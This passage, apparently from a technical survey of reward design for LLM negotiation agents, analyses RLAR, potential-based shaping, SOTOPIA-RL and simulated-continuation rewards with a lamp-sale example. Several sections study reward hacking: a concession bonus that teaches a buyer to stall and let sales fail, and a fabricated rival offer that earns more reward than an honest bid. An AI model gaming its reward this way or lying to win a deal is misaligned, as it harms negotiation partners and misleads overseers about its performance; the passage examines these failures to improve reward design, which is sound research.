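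Choosing programs by true utility should also work for negotiation, but another of their measures would not. They count it as a good sign when both cooks' bonuses rise and fall together. In the lamp sale, one side's gain is the other's loss, so code that made both parties' rewards for the price rise together would probably be wrong.

### Verifiers for training a language model

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used generated reward code to train language models in *RLAR*. For each training question, an agent built on GPT-5 checks whether its library has a suitable way to score the answer. If not, the agent either writes a checker in Python or downloads a reward model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A mathematics checker might extract the final answer and compare it with the correct one, while a programming checker runs tests. A separate step reviews and runs new code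 before adding it to the library.

The researchers used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, programming, translation and chat. For the "researchers' own rewards" row, they chose a suitable reward for each kind of task.

| Reward | Llama, average | Qwen, average | Llama, chat | Qwen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| Researchers' own rewards | 33.6 | 44.4 | 63.9 | 74.6 |
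| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 | 67.0 | 74.8 |

Feng and colleagues highlight average improvements of 10.4% and 61.9%, but those are over the untrained models. RLAR's lead over the GPT-5 judge is less than two points, though it used 23.7 million API tokens instead of 120 million and 72 GPU hours instead of 288.

The judge did better than RLAR on chat, and RLAR left Llama slightly worse at it than before training. GPT-5 also graded the chat tests, which may have favoured the models it had trained. Still, the pattern makes sense because code can check a number more easily than a conversation. When Feng and colleagues removed the agent that writes checkers, scores in mathematics and programming dropped. In a negotiation, a checker could verify the price and the formal moves, but a judge or a reward model would still have to assess the talk.

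### A bonus that makes failure score highest

Researchers who write negotiation rewards by hand often add terms for good bargaining behavior. *INA* (2023), for example, used a reward with separate terms for consistent intent, the price gap, negotiation strategy and interactiveness. A language model might also add such terms, which can do harm even when they look sensible.

Suppose the language model writes a reward for the lamp buyer, with the same $50 budget and $30 cost as before. This time the seller speaks first and asks for $48. The program starts with the buyer's share of the surplus and adds 0.1 every time the seller lowers its price, because concessions usually lead to better deals. The table shows five possible negotiations.

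| Ending | Seller's prices | Surplus share | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $34 | 48, 34 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Deal at $36 | 48, 38, 36 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Deal at $44 | 48, 47, 46, 45, 44 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No deal | 48, then ten cuts of $1 to 38 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No deal | 48 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who draws out ten small concessions and then lets the sale fail gets the highest reward. If the first four negotiations form a GRPO group, the failed one has an advantage of +1.15 and the two best deals have only +0.23 each, so training would teach the buyer to stall.

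The turn limit affects whether anyone notices the flaw. In Liu and colleagues' six-round format, the seller can lower its price at most five times after its first ask, so a failed negotiation could earn no more than 0.5, and the $36 deal would still earn more. Tabacof and Joglekar's twelve-round format leaves room for all ten concessions. A reward program that seems safe in short negotiations can therefore fail in longer ones.

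### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Potential-based shaping fixes this by giving rewards for progress that cancel out by the end. It uses a potential, which is a number that depends only on the current state. For the lamp buyer, the potential can be the share of the surplus that the seller's current ask would leave:

Φ = (50 − ask) / 20

The potential is 0.1 at the opening ask of $48, 0.6 at $38 and 0.7 at $36. The program sets it to zero when the negotiation ends, with or without a deal. The bonus for each step is the potential after the step minus the potential before it.

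To find the total bonus, add up the steps of a negotiation that goes through states s₀, s₁ and so on to its end, s_T:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The last is zero and the first is 0.1, so the total is always −0.1.

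| Ending | Bonuses | Total bonus | Surplus share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $36 | +0.5, +0.1, −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| No deal after ten cuts of $1 | +0.05 ten times, −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The deal now scores higher than the failure, by exactly the difference in surplus.

The faulty bonus of 0.1 per concession is the same as a potential of 0.1 times the number of concessions so far, except that it lacks the final step that brings the potential back to zero. With that step, the $36 deal would score 0.7 and the failed negotiation 0. A potential based on the ask is still better, because ten small concessions then earn no more before the negotiation ends than one large concession that lowers the ask by the same total.

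If a program adds all the bonuses into one terminal reward, they don't help GRPO. They lower the reward of every negotiation over this lamp by the same 0.1, and subtracting the group's average removes that difference. The bonuses can only help if training credits each turn separately with the rewards that follow it. In the $36 deal, the buyer's message before the drop from $48 to $38 then gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the message before the drop to $36 gets 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The message before the larger concession gets more credit, although the seller might have made that concession whatever the buyer wrote.

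With the step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the bonuses no longer cancel exactly when negotiations differ in length. This version subtracts an average from each step's reward before adding the rewards up, so the total also depends on how many steps are left.

### What the theorem requires

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding potential-based bonuses leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the bonus shifts the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The guarantee depends on several details that a generated program could get wrong.

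The potential must depend only on the state. In a negotiation, the state includes the dialogue so far, so the potential can use a count of past concessions. A separate bonus for the buyer's wording at each turn is not a difference in potential and could change which message is best.

If the learning algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ, each bonus has to be γΦ(after) − Φ(before), with the same γ. Otherwise the buyer receives nearly the full bonus for a concession, while discounting shrinks the deduction that should cancel it at the end. *SAT-MARL* (2020) gave up the guarantee by using a γ of 1.0 for the bonuses and mostly 0.95 for learning, but reported little practical effect.

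The potential also has to return to zero when the negotiation ends. If the program left it at the value of the last price, failure would again score higher than a profitable sale. A failed negotiation that stopped at $38 would score 0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while a deal at $46 would score 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If the buyer speaks first, the sum has to start before the seller's first ask, from a fixed potential. If it started at the first ask, a buyer whose opening message brought that ask down to $40 would lose 0.5 instead of 0.1.

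Even when all of this is right, the theorem covers only which policies are optimal, and training may not find one. *SAT-MARL* notes that shaping can help or hurt performance, depending on the task. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the guarantee can hold even if human feedback or an outer optimisation loop changes the potential during training. The effect on learning over a limited time can still be good or bad.

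This makes a potential fairly safe for a language model to write. A poor one could still slow learning, but it wouldn't change which policy is best. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o split robot tasks into subtasks and write a function that measures progress through them, which they used as the potential. On some long tasks, their policies succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. Their policies also received a description of the current subtask, so the potential may not explain the whole gain.

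If the seller is a frozen model, it is part of the buyer's environment, so the single-agent theorem applies. If both sides learn, the relevant result is about Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that giving each player a potential-based bonus leaves these equilibria unchanged, and that any other form of bonus may change them in some game.

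However, bargaining usually has many equilibria. If the buyer refuses to pay more than $40 and the seller refuses to take less, neither gains by changing, and the same is true at $35 or $45. Under the theorem, a bonus preserves all of these equilibria, but it could still affect which one training reaches, and therefore the price.

Potential-based shaping can't add a new objective, so the base reward still has to be right. If the client wants an honest buyer, the base reward has to include the penalty for lying, because a penalty written as a potential would cancel out over the negotiation.

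### Checks before training

Unit tests run a program on cases with known answers. For the lamp buyer, a $36 deal should give a surplus share of 0.7, a $50 deal should give 0, and a deal above the budget should give a negative number. Urgun and Gungor also reject programs that give different outputs for the same input or fail when data is missing, and they clip outputs to a fixed range.

The concession bonus could pass all of these tests, because the code runs correctly and its surplus term is right. A more useful test changes something that shouldn't affect the reward, such as how many steps the seller takes to lower its price. If the seller drops from $48 to $38 in ten steps instead of one and no deal follows, the reward with the concession bonus rises from 0.1 to 1.0, while the reward with the potential stays at −0.1.

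Researchers can also compare the program's ranking of negotiations with the ranking by true utility, as they can with a judge's scores. The five negotiations in the bonus example form ten pairs, and in nine of them one negotiation is clearly better for the buyer. The concession bonus ranks five of those nine pairs correctly, ties one and reverses three. The long failed negotiation is in all three reversed pairs, so a test set without it would contain no reversals. An untrained buyer may never produce such a negotiation, so someone has to write examples of stalling and other tricks.

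If the environment doesn't provide the true utility, the ranking of sample behavior has to come from another source. In Su and colleagues' CARD system, a language model judges whether sample behavior fits the objective, so some revisions of the reward don't need a new training run. They also suggest having a second model review the code, using fixed templates and getting human approval. One such template asks the language model for a potential instead of a whole reward. A model that reviews its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake, so a person should rank at least some of the examples.

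A short trial run that records the surplus separately from the reward can reveal tricks that nobody thought of. For the stalling buyer, the reward would climb towards 1.0 while the surplus fell to zero.

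## Sotopia-RL: a language model that divides credit among turns

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide the judge's score among the policy's messages, in order to separate the good messages in a conversation from the bad ones. The policy is trained and tested in SOTOPIA, and the results below are averages over negotiation and SOTOPIA's other kinds of situation.

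### From a finished conversation to a reward for each message

The training data are conversations in which GPT models play both characters. When a conversation is over, GPT-4o reads all of it and rates how important each of a character's messages was to that character's final score. A message with no effect gets 0, one with a moderate effect gets 1 or 2, and one with a significant effect gets 3. These ratings become shares between 0 and 1, and each share multiplies the score:

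message reward = conversation score × message's share

The shares don't have to add up to 1, so several messages can each earn the full score. Yu and colleagues repeat this for three of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions: goal completion, relationship and knowledge. They rescale each dimension's results to between 0 and 1, then average the three.

Suppose the lamp buyer writes four messages and gets the lamp for $36. The judge gives the buyer 8 for its goal, 2 for the relationship and 4 for knowledge. The ratings and scores here are invented.

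| Buyer's message | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks why the seller is selling | 1/3 × 8 = 2.67 | 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.43 |
| Mentions the scratch, offers $33 | 2/3 × 8 = 5.33 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 | 0.39 |
| Offers $36 with collection today | 1 × 8 = 8 | 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 0.46 |
| Thanks the seller | 0 × 8 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 0.23 |

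The last column assumes that the training data cover the full range of each scale. For the $33 offer, a goal value of 5.33 out of 10 becomes 0.53. A relationship value of 0, halfway between −5 and 5, becomes 0.5, and a knowledge value of 1.33 becomes 0.13. Their average is 0.39.

The opening question gets a higher reward than the $33 offer, although the offer contributed twice as much to the goal. A client who wants a long relationship with the seller might accept that, but one who cares only about the price would not.

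### Why the rescaling has to cover the whole dataset

The method rescales a value by subtracting the lowest value for that dimension and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. Yu and colleagues state that they use the range across the dataset, though the notation in the formula could also mean the range within one conversation.

The distinction matters because within one conversation the final score would cancel out. If G is a positive goal score and a is a message's share, the rescaled value would be

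(G·a − G·a_min) / (G·a_max − G·a_min) = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

The right-hand side doesn't contain G. The $36 offer would get 1.0 whether the buyer's goal score was 8 or 2, so the policy would learn as much from the best message in a poor negotiation as from the best message in a good one. With the dataset's range, the offer gets 0.8 when the goal score is 8 and 0.2 when it is 2. Relationship scores can be negative, and a negative score would reverse the order of the messages, but the size of the score would still have no effect.

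Using the whole dataset makes the real weights of the three dimensions depend on the most extreme conversations in it, even though the dimensions are nominally weighted equally. For example, if the relationship values in the data only ran from −1 to 4, one point of relationship would count twice as much as one point of goal completion.

### How the policy learns from single messages

GPT-4o's labels depend on how the conversation ended, which is unknown while the policy is still writing. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model to predict each label from the character's goal and the dialogue up to that message. The reward model and the policy both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy first learns to imitate the GPT conversations (behavior cloning) and then trains with GRPO.

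In this version of GRPO, the group consists of 16 replies to the same point in a conversation. If the seller has just asked for $38, the policy writes 16 possible answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The conversation doesn't have to continue from any of them, so training takes much less compute than playing out whole negotiations. But each reply's reward is only the reward model's prediction for that reply, and includes nothing from later messages. A question that prepares a good offer two turns later gets a high reward only if the reward model has learned that such questions tend to receive credit.

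The reward model is trained to minimize squared error, so its best prediction is the average label for similar messages at the same point in a conversation. If the $36 offer earned 0.46 in two-thirds of similar conversations and 0.16 in the rest, the best prediction would be 0.36. Averaging removes some of the luck from the labels. However, the average reflects how GPT models continued those conversations, and a trained policy with a different partner may continue them differently.

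### Four rules for dividing the score

Yu and colleagues compared their rule, direct attribution, with three others. The second column of the table shows each rule applied to the lamp buyer's goal score of 8. The other columns show the average goal score of a policy trained with that rule on goal completion alone. The hard set has 14 scenarios with ten pairs of characters each, and the full set has 90 scenarios with two pairs each. GPT-4o is the judge, and the behavior-cloned model is the partner.

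| Rule | Rewards for the four messages | Hard set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (behavior cloning) | n/a | 6.76 | 7.80 |
| Uniform: every message gets the score | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.61 | 6.76 |
| Singular: one message gets the score | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 6.64 | 7.72 |
| Scaled: the shares add up to 1 | 1.33, 2.67, 4, 0 | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Direct: each share is independent | 2.67, 5.33, 8, 0 | 7.21 | 8.11 |

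On the hard set, only direct attribution improved on behavior cloning. Uniform rewards made the policy more than a point worse on both sets, which suggests that copying one score to every message can substantially harm the policy when training compares single replies. How much is uncertain because the paper defines the uniform rule in two ways. The rule in the main text gives every message the full score, while the one in the appendix divides the score by the number of messages. Under the appendix's rule, a buyer that finished in two messages would earn 4 for each instead of 2, so the reward would favour short conversations.

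Scaled and direct attribution rank the messages within one conversation identically, but they can rank messages from different conversations differently. If three of the buyer's messages were all highly important, the scaled rule would give each 2.67 and the direct rule would give each 8. Under the scaled rule, an important message gets a smaller reward when the buyer's other messages are also important.

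All of these rules handle harmful messages poorly. The singular rule gives the whole score to the most critical message, "whether it is bad or good impact" in the prompt's wording. If that message were a blunder in a conversation that scored 4, it would earn 4 and every other message would earn 0. The direct rule's prompt also instructs GPT-4o to rate how critical a message is and ignore its quality. Its instructions for the goal dimension partly contradict this by calling for low ratings when the other side responds badly.

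The relationship score can correct the error. Suppose the buyer greets the seller, then insults the lamp, and the seller walks out. The judge gives 2 for the goal and −3 for the relationship, and GPT-4o rates the insult as critical to both scores and the greeting as critical to neither. With goal completion alone, the insult gets a reward of 0.2 and the greeting gets 0. After averaging in the relationship score and a knowledge score of 0, the insult gets 0.13 and the greeting gets 0.17. This may be one reason the three dimensions worked better together, though Yu and colleagues don't test it.

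### What hindsight adds

GPT-4o can read the seller's answer before it rates the offer. To measure how much this helps, Yu and colleagues also trained on labels that GPT-4o assigned during the conversation, when it could read only the earlier messages.

| Training | Goal score, hard set |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning only | 6.76 |
| Reinforcement learning, labels without hindsight | 6.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, labels with hindsight | 7.81 |

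Reinforcement learning produced no improvement when the language model scored each turn without seeing what happened later in the conversation. Judging whether a $33 offer looks sensible is apparently much less useful than knowing that the seller then lowered the price by $10.

The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o needed the other side's replies or only the final result, because an unfinished conversation has neither. The uniform rule gives a partial answer. Its rewards contain the final score but no judgment about individual messages, and it did worse than behavior cloning, so the final score alone wasn't enough.

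Judging messages in hindsight also gives too much credit to those that happened to come before a good result. If the seller had already decided to accept anything above $35, any offer of $36 would look decisive in the transcript. The reward model's averaging helps when such luck varies between conversations, but not when simulated sellers habitually give in after the third offer, because that offer will then get high credit whatever it contains.

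### Rewards for relationship and knowledge

Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the goal score by another 0.60 points. The table compares several combinations, all with direct attribution. Secret-keeping is scored from −10 to 0, and none of the rewards includes it.

| Dimensions in the reward | Goal score, hard set | Secret-keeping, full set |
|---|---|---|
| None (behavior cloning) | 6.76 | −0.09 |
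| Goal | 7.21 | −0.06 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | −0.03 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | −0.03 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | −0.61 |
| The same three, goal counted twice | 7.05 | −1.31 |
| The same three plus believability | 6.30 | −0.08 |

A policy trained only to improve relationships achieved its goals as well as one trained on the goals themselves. Pleasant conversation may make partners more willing to agree, and it may also lead the judge to give higher goal scores. Relationship training hardly changed the judge's score for financial and material benefits, the dimension closest to a price. That score was 0.56 after behavior cloning, 0.59 after relationship training and 0.91 after goal training. It is only limited evidence about either explanation, because many of the scenarios don't involve money.

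Yu and colleagues say the combination makes the reward model more robust. They write in the main text that the choice of weights has little impact, but in their appendix every other weighting they tried lowered the score. Counting the goal twice gave an especially odd result, because that reward lies between the equal mixture and the goal alone, yet training on it produced a lower score than training on either. Large differences between training runs could explain this, but the paper gives only one score for each setting.

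The average of all seven dimensions rose from 3.55 to 3.94 on the full set even though secret-keeping got worse, because gains on other dimensions outweighed the loss. Secret-keeping may have dropped because talking about oneself builds rapport and encourages the partner to share information in return. SOTOPIA's secrets are personal rather than financial, but a buyer with the same habit might mention its budget.

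### GPT-4o as the partner

Yu and colleagues also tested the full method with GPT-4o as the partner, and the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard set. In the same role, GPT-4o scored 6.97, DeepSeek-V3 6.69 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.64. The best of four other methods for training the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.87. On the full set, the trained model scored 8.31, slightly below Claude's 8.42. A method called AMPO scored 7.50 on the hard set, but its model writes more than 640 tokens per message on average, including private reasoning.

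Yu and colleagues argue that a policy that only imitated GPT-4o could at best match its score, so a higher score shows that the policy has learned something more. But GPT-4o also wrote the reward labels and judged the test, so the higher score may only reflect GPT-4o's preferences. The lead of 0.20 is also smaller than the 0.22 difference between this score and the 7.39 that the paper reports elsewhere for what appears to be the same policy, partner and judge.

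### Testing the claim that there is no reward hacking

Yu and colleagues argue that the gains don't come from reward hacking, since they hold across five judges, five partners and a set of human ratings.

All five judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) scored the full method above goal-only training, and goal-only training above behavior cloning. The full method scored 0.56 to 0.90 points higher than goal-only training, depending on the judge. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the policy learned a preference specific to GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence against a preference that all the judges share, such as one for warm and detailed messages. The policy's messages became about twice as long as after behavior cloning, and the comparison doesn't control for length.

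The partner tests are less consistent. The full method achieved the highest goal score with every partner, but its lead over behavior cloning was only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 1.48 with GPT-4o. With Claude, its average over all seven dimensions was 3.24, lower than behavior cloning's 3.35. Goal-only training did worse than behavior cloning with both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, so its benefit depended on the partner. GPT-4o judged all of these conversations, so changing the partner can't reveal a problem with the judge.

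The human ratings are the most direct test. The table includes SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (*SOTOPIA-π*, 2024) trained a model first on an expert model's conversations and then on those of its own conversations that a language model had rated highly.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
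| Goal only, direct attribution | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Full method | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

From SOTOPIA-π to the full method, the score given by GPT-4o rose by 0.97 and the score given by people rose by 0.48. Almost all of the gap between these gains arose in the last step, when Yu and colleagues added relationship and knowledge to the reward. That step raised the GPT-4o score by 0.60 and the human score by only 0.09. The earlier step, from SOTOPIA-π to goal-only training, had raised them by similar amounts, 0.37 and 0.39. Taken at face value, dividing credit among messages made the conversations better, while the extra dimensions mainly made them more appealing to GPT-4o.

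The sample is too small to establish this. People rated 28 conversations per method, two from each hard scenario. Two of four internal annotators rated each conversation without knowing which method had produced it. The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied. If their standard deviation was 2 points, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.53, ignoring any benefit from using the same scenarios. The gain of 0.09 in human ratings would then be compatible with both no improvement and the 0.60 gain in the judge's ratings. Even the overall gain of 0.48 in human ratings could be due to chance. It would take about 270 conversations per method to detect a true difference of that size 80% of the time.

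GPT-4o's averages in this comparison also match those from the full test of the hard set, which has 140 conversations. The people and the judge therefore seem to have scored different samples, which may explain part of the gap.

Yu and colleagues also point out that the correlation between human and GPT-4o scores rose from 0.674 for SOTOPIA-π to 0.866 for the full method. A high correlation shows that GPT-4o and the human raters tend to prefer the same conversations within one method. It can't rule out that GPT-4o's scores are inflated, because adding a point to its score for every conversation from that method would leave the correlation unchanged.

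Other work also gives reason to expect inflated scores. Wang and colleagues found that language-model judges overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction. *One Model, All Roles*, which describes a self-play method tested partly in SOTOPIA, lists reward hacking among its practical problems.

A test of the reward model adds to the doubt. Yu and colleagues had the behavior-cloned model write several replies at each turn and used the reward model to pick the best one. The full method's reward model raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85. The reward model based on scaled attribution raised it to 7.20, although training with it had produced a weaker policy. If the full method's reward model reliably scores good replies higher, it is surprising that using it to pick replies helped so little when training on the same rewards added a full point. These results don't contradict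 each other, because training can produce replies that the cloned model would never write, but it remains unclear what the policy learned to write.

The human ratings don't show reward hacking in the narrow sense of *Correlated Proxies*, where the true reward must fall below the base policy's. The average human rating rose at each step in the table. But the base policy here is the behavior-cloned model, and the table omits its human rating, although the appendix lists behavior cloning among the four methods that people rated. The published evidence therefore doesn't prove the claim of no reward hacking. Using the method in an environment with stated utility, such as CaSiNo, would test that claim better.

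### When language models agree about credit

Yu and colleagues had several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen2.5-7B, label the same conversations. The rank correlations between their labels exceeded 0.7, so a cheaper model could probably replace GPT-4o as the labeller. Yu and colleagues also call the labels reliable, but agreement between models doesn't show that they are.

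Two sets of ratings can have a correlation of 0.7 and still disagree about which message mattered most. Suppose one model rates the importance of the lamp buyer's four messages as 1, 2, 3 and 0, while another rates them 1, 3, 2 and 0. The models disagree about whether the scratch or the offer to collect today mattered most, yet their rank correlation is 0.8. A correlation can be high largely because the models agree that greetings and thanks matter little.

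Models can also agree on a wrong label, because they read the same transcript and may favour the same plausible explanation, for example that the last offer before a deal secured it. The transcript may lack the information that any labeller would need, as in Zhang's example of the firm and soft buyer. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of four people on 20 conversations. This tests whether GPT-4o reads a conversation the way people do, but both could be wrong about which message lowered the price.

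Feng, Jiang and colleagues make a similar objection in *SAVOIR* (2026). They say that the credit language models assign is retrospective and lacks theoretical grounding. They propose dividing credit with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A message's Shapley value is its average contribution to the result over every order in which the messages could be added.

Suppose the buyer would get 0.1 of the surplus without mentioning the scratch or offering to collect today, 0.5 with the scratch alone, 0.1 with collection alone and 0.7 with both. Mentioning the scratch adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. Offering to collect adds 0 or 0.2, so its value is 0.1. The two values add up to the 0.6 that the messages gained together. The division follows from clear principles, but three of the four numbers are for negotiations that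 never took place, so someone has to estimate them, and any error in the estimates carries over into the credit.

### A false claim that wins the deal

Suppose that instead of offering $36, the lamp buyer invents a rival offer, and the seller comes down to $34, which raises the goal score from 8 to 9. The instructions for rating goal importance define an effective message as one that gets a positive response, so the lie earns a share of 1. If the judge doesn't notice the lie and the other scores stay the same, the message's final reward is 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the honest offer. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because the labeller can see that the lie worked.

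Even if the judge notices the lie, the reward may not fall much. If the judge lowers the relationship score to −1 and GPT-4o attributes the whole drop to the false claim, the relationship part of the claim's reward falls from 0.57 to 0.40. The final reward is 0.43, only 0.02 below the honest offer's. In a real sale, the seller may never find out about the lie, so a judge asked about the relationship could reasonably leave the score unchanged.

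SOTOPIA has a dimension for breaking social rules, scored from −10 to 0, but the training reward doesn't use it. The judge's average score on that dimension hardly changed during training, and on the hard set it was −0.06 before and after. This is reassuring only to the extent that the judge can recognise a false claim from the transcript and the characters' profiles. Yu and colleagues' separate safety tests measured toxic text and answers to moral questions, neither of which involves misleading a partner. They acknowledge that current tests could miss manipulative or deceptive behavior.

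Adding social rules as a fourth dimension would be easy, and its negative scale suits the method. If the judge gives −4 and GPT-4o attributes that score to the lie, that message gets −4 and the others get 0. After rescaling and averaging, the detected lie would earn 0.48 and the honest offer 0.59, so the penalty would grow from 0.02 to 0.12. However, the poor result with believability suggests that an extra dimension can disrupt training in ways this arithmetic doesn't capture. The lie would also have to be detected in the labelled conversations. The reward model's input includes the buyer's private goal, so it could learn to treat a rival offer as suspicious when the goal doesn't mention it, but only if some labels penalise such claims.

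## Scoring a turn by simulating the rest of the conversation

A language model that reads a finished negotiation can only estimate what would have happened if the buyer had written something else. Simulation tests this by having the policy write a candidate reply and language models write both sides of the rest of the conversation several times. The reply's reward is the average result.

Suppose the lamp seller has just asked for $38 and the policy writes two candidate replies. Four simulations of each might end like this:

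| Buyer's reply | Simulated endings | Shares of the surplus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers $36 with collection today | $36, $36, $38, $38 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Repeats $33 as a final offer | $34, $34, no deal, no deal | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.40 |

The final offer can lead to a lower price, but half the sales fall through, so the $36 offer gets the higher reward. Scoring the offers this way doesn't require a model to judge how persuasive either message sounds.

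### Simulated users for a helpful assistant

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, developed this kind of reward for assistants that help people write documents, write code or solve mathematics problems. For a reply m that follows a conversation h with a user whose goal is g, the reward is

reward(m) = E[R(h, m, rest of the conversation | g)]

where E is the average over the ways the conversation might continue. R is a score for the whole conversation. It adds up success at the task and a judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, then subtracts a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and pursues a goal that the assistant can't see. verl's *Recipe* (2025), an implementation of the method for a training library, gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and each token a weight of −0.0001, so 1,000 extra tokens cost a tenth of a correct answer.

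Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model prompted to ask more questions. One version of the trained model was 16.5% accurate in mathematics, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and the judge rated its engagement with document writers at 92 out of 100, compared with 62. On document writing, simulated rewards also produced better documents in shorter conversations than rewards based only on the immediate reply.

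In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Training against a simulated user can therefore help real users, at least when the assistant and the user want the same thing, unlike a seller and a buyer negotiating a price.

### A simulated seller on CraigslistBargain

*STRETCH the Boundaries* applies the method to bargaining. The policy plays the buyer and GPT-4o-mini plays the seller, and a reply's reward depends on how many continuations end in a deal. The paper doesn't give the number of continuations per reply. Its main text describes the reward differently, as a judge's joint score for reaching a deal and following a consistent strategy.

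The same model also acts as the Scaffolder, which takes an item and its price and writes a constraint for the buyer, such as a target of $150 and a maximum of $180. GPT-4o-mini then scores the finished dialogue 1 if the deal strictly satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't.

The Scaffolder's own reward depends on how often a frozen copy of the buyer succeeds. If p is the success rate over eight attempts, the reward is (p(1 − p))^α, where α controls how sharply the reward peaks. With α = 1, a constraint that the buyer meets in four of the eight attempts earns 0.25, one met in seven earns 0.11, and one met in all or none earns 0. This keeps the targets near the limit of the buyer's ability and makes groups of identical results less likely.

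Each training step updates the Scaffolder and then the buyer. At the end of each epoch, the model also trains on its own successful constraints and conversations. The table shows the results for two base models. Prices are shown as fractions of the initial price, so lower is better for the buyer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: success rate | Qwen2.5-7B: price | Llama-3.1-8B: success rate | Llama-3.1-8B: price |
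|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Absolute Zero | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| R-Zero | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| DMNA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| STRETCH | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero also train a model on problems it generates, while DMNA was designed for negotiation. STRETCH closed more deals and got lower prices than all three. With Qwen, its lead over Absolute Zero is 0.06 for success and 0.07 for price in the paper's text, but 0.12 and 0.14 in the paper's table.

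We can learn little from these results about the effect of simulated continuations, because the researchers didn't test the same system with an ordinary terminal reward. Other parts of the method clearly matter, since the Qwen buyer's success rate falls to 0.47 without the training on successful conversations and to 0.64 with separate adapters (small sets of trainable weights) for the two roles.

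GPT-4o-mini also plays the seller and takes part in the evaluation. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from adapting to that model, and that ruling this out would require tests with people or a different simulator.

### A $49 deal can count as much as a $35 deal

Simulation estimates whatever the designer chooses to average. If any deal within the lamp buyer's $50 budget counts as a success, a price of $49 scores the same as a price of $35. In this invented example, that changes which reply gets the higher reward:

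| Buyer's reply | Simulated endings | Share that end in a deal | Average share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a small discount | $49 four times | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Insists on a large discount | $35 twice, no deal twice | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Counting deals favors the small discount, even though it earns the buyer an average of $1 and the large discount earns $7.50. Averaging the surplus instead fixes this and needs no extra simulations, since the existing ones already produce the prices. However, the environment must specify both sides' private limits.

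The Scaffolder's constraints partly fix this problem. With a target of $35, the $49 deal would count as a failure, and harder targets during training may explain why the buyer's prices fell. But every price that satisfies the constraint still earns the same reward, so the buyer gains nothing by beating its target.

The constraints can also contradict themselves. One from late in training sets an absolute limit of $110 but includes an instruction to offer $115 if the seller rejects $100. A buyer that follows this instruction and pays $115 breaks the limit. The paper presents this constraint as an example of growing complexity. For mathematical problems, a program rejects impossible constraints, but the negotiation version has no equivalent check. The Scaffolder's reward depends only on the success rate, so a contradictory constraint that the buyer meets half the time gets the maximum reward.

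### Sampling error and the cost of reducing it

Each simulation is one random sample of how the negotiation might end. If a reply leads to a deal with probability p, the standard error of its estimated success rate after n simulations is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When the success rate p is 0.5, four simulations give a standard error of 0.25 and sixteen give 0.125, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. The Scaffolder targets this success rate, where the error is largest.

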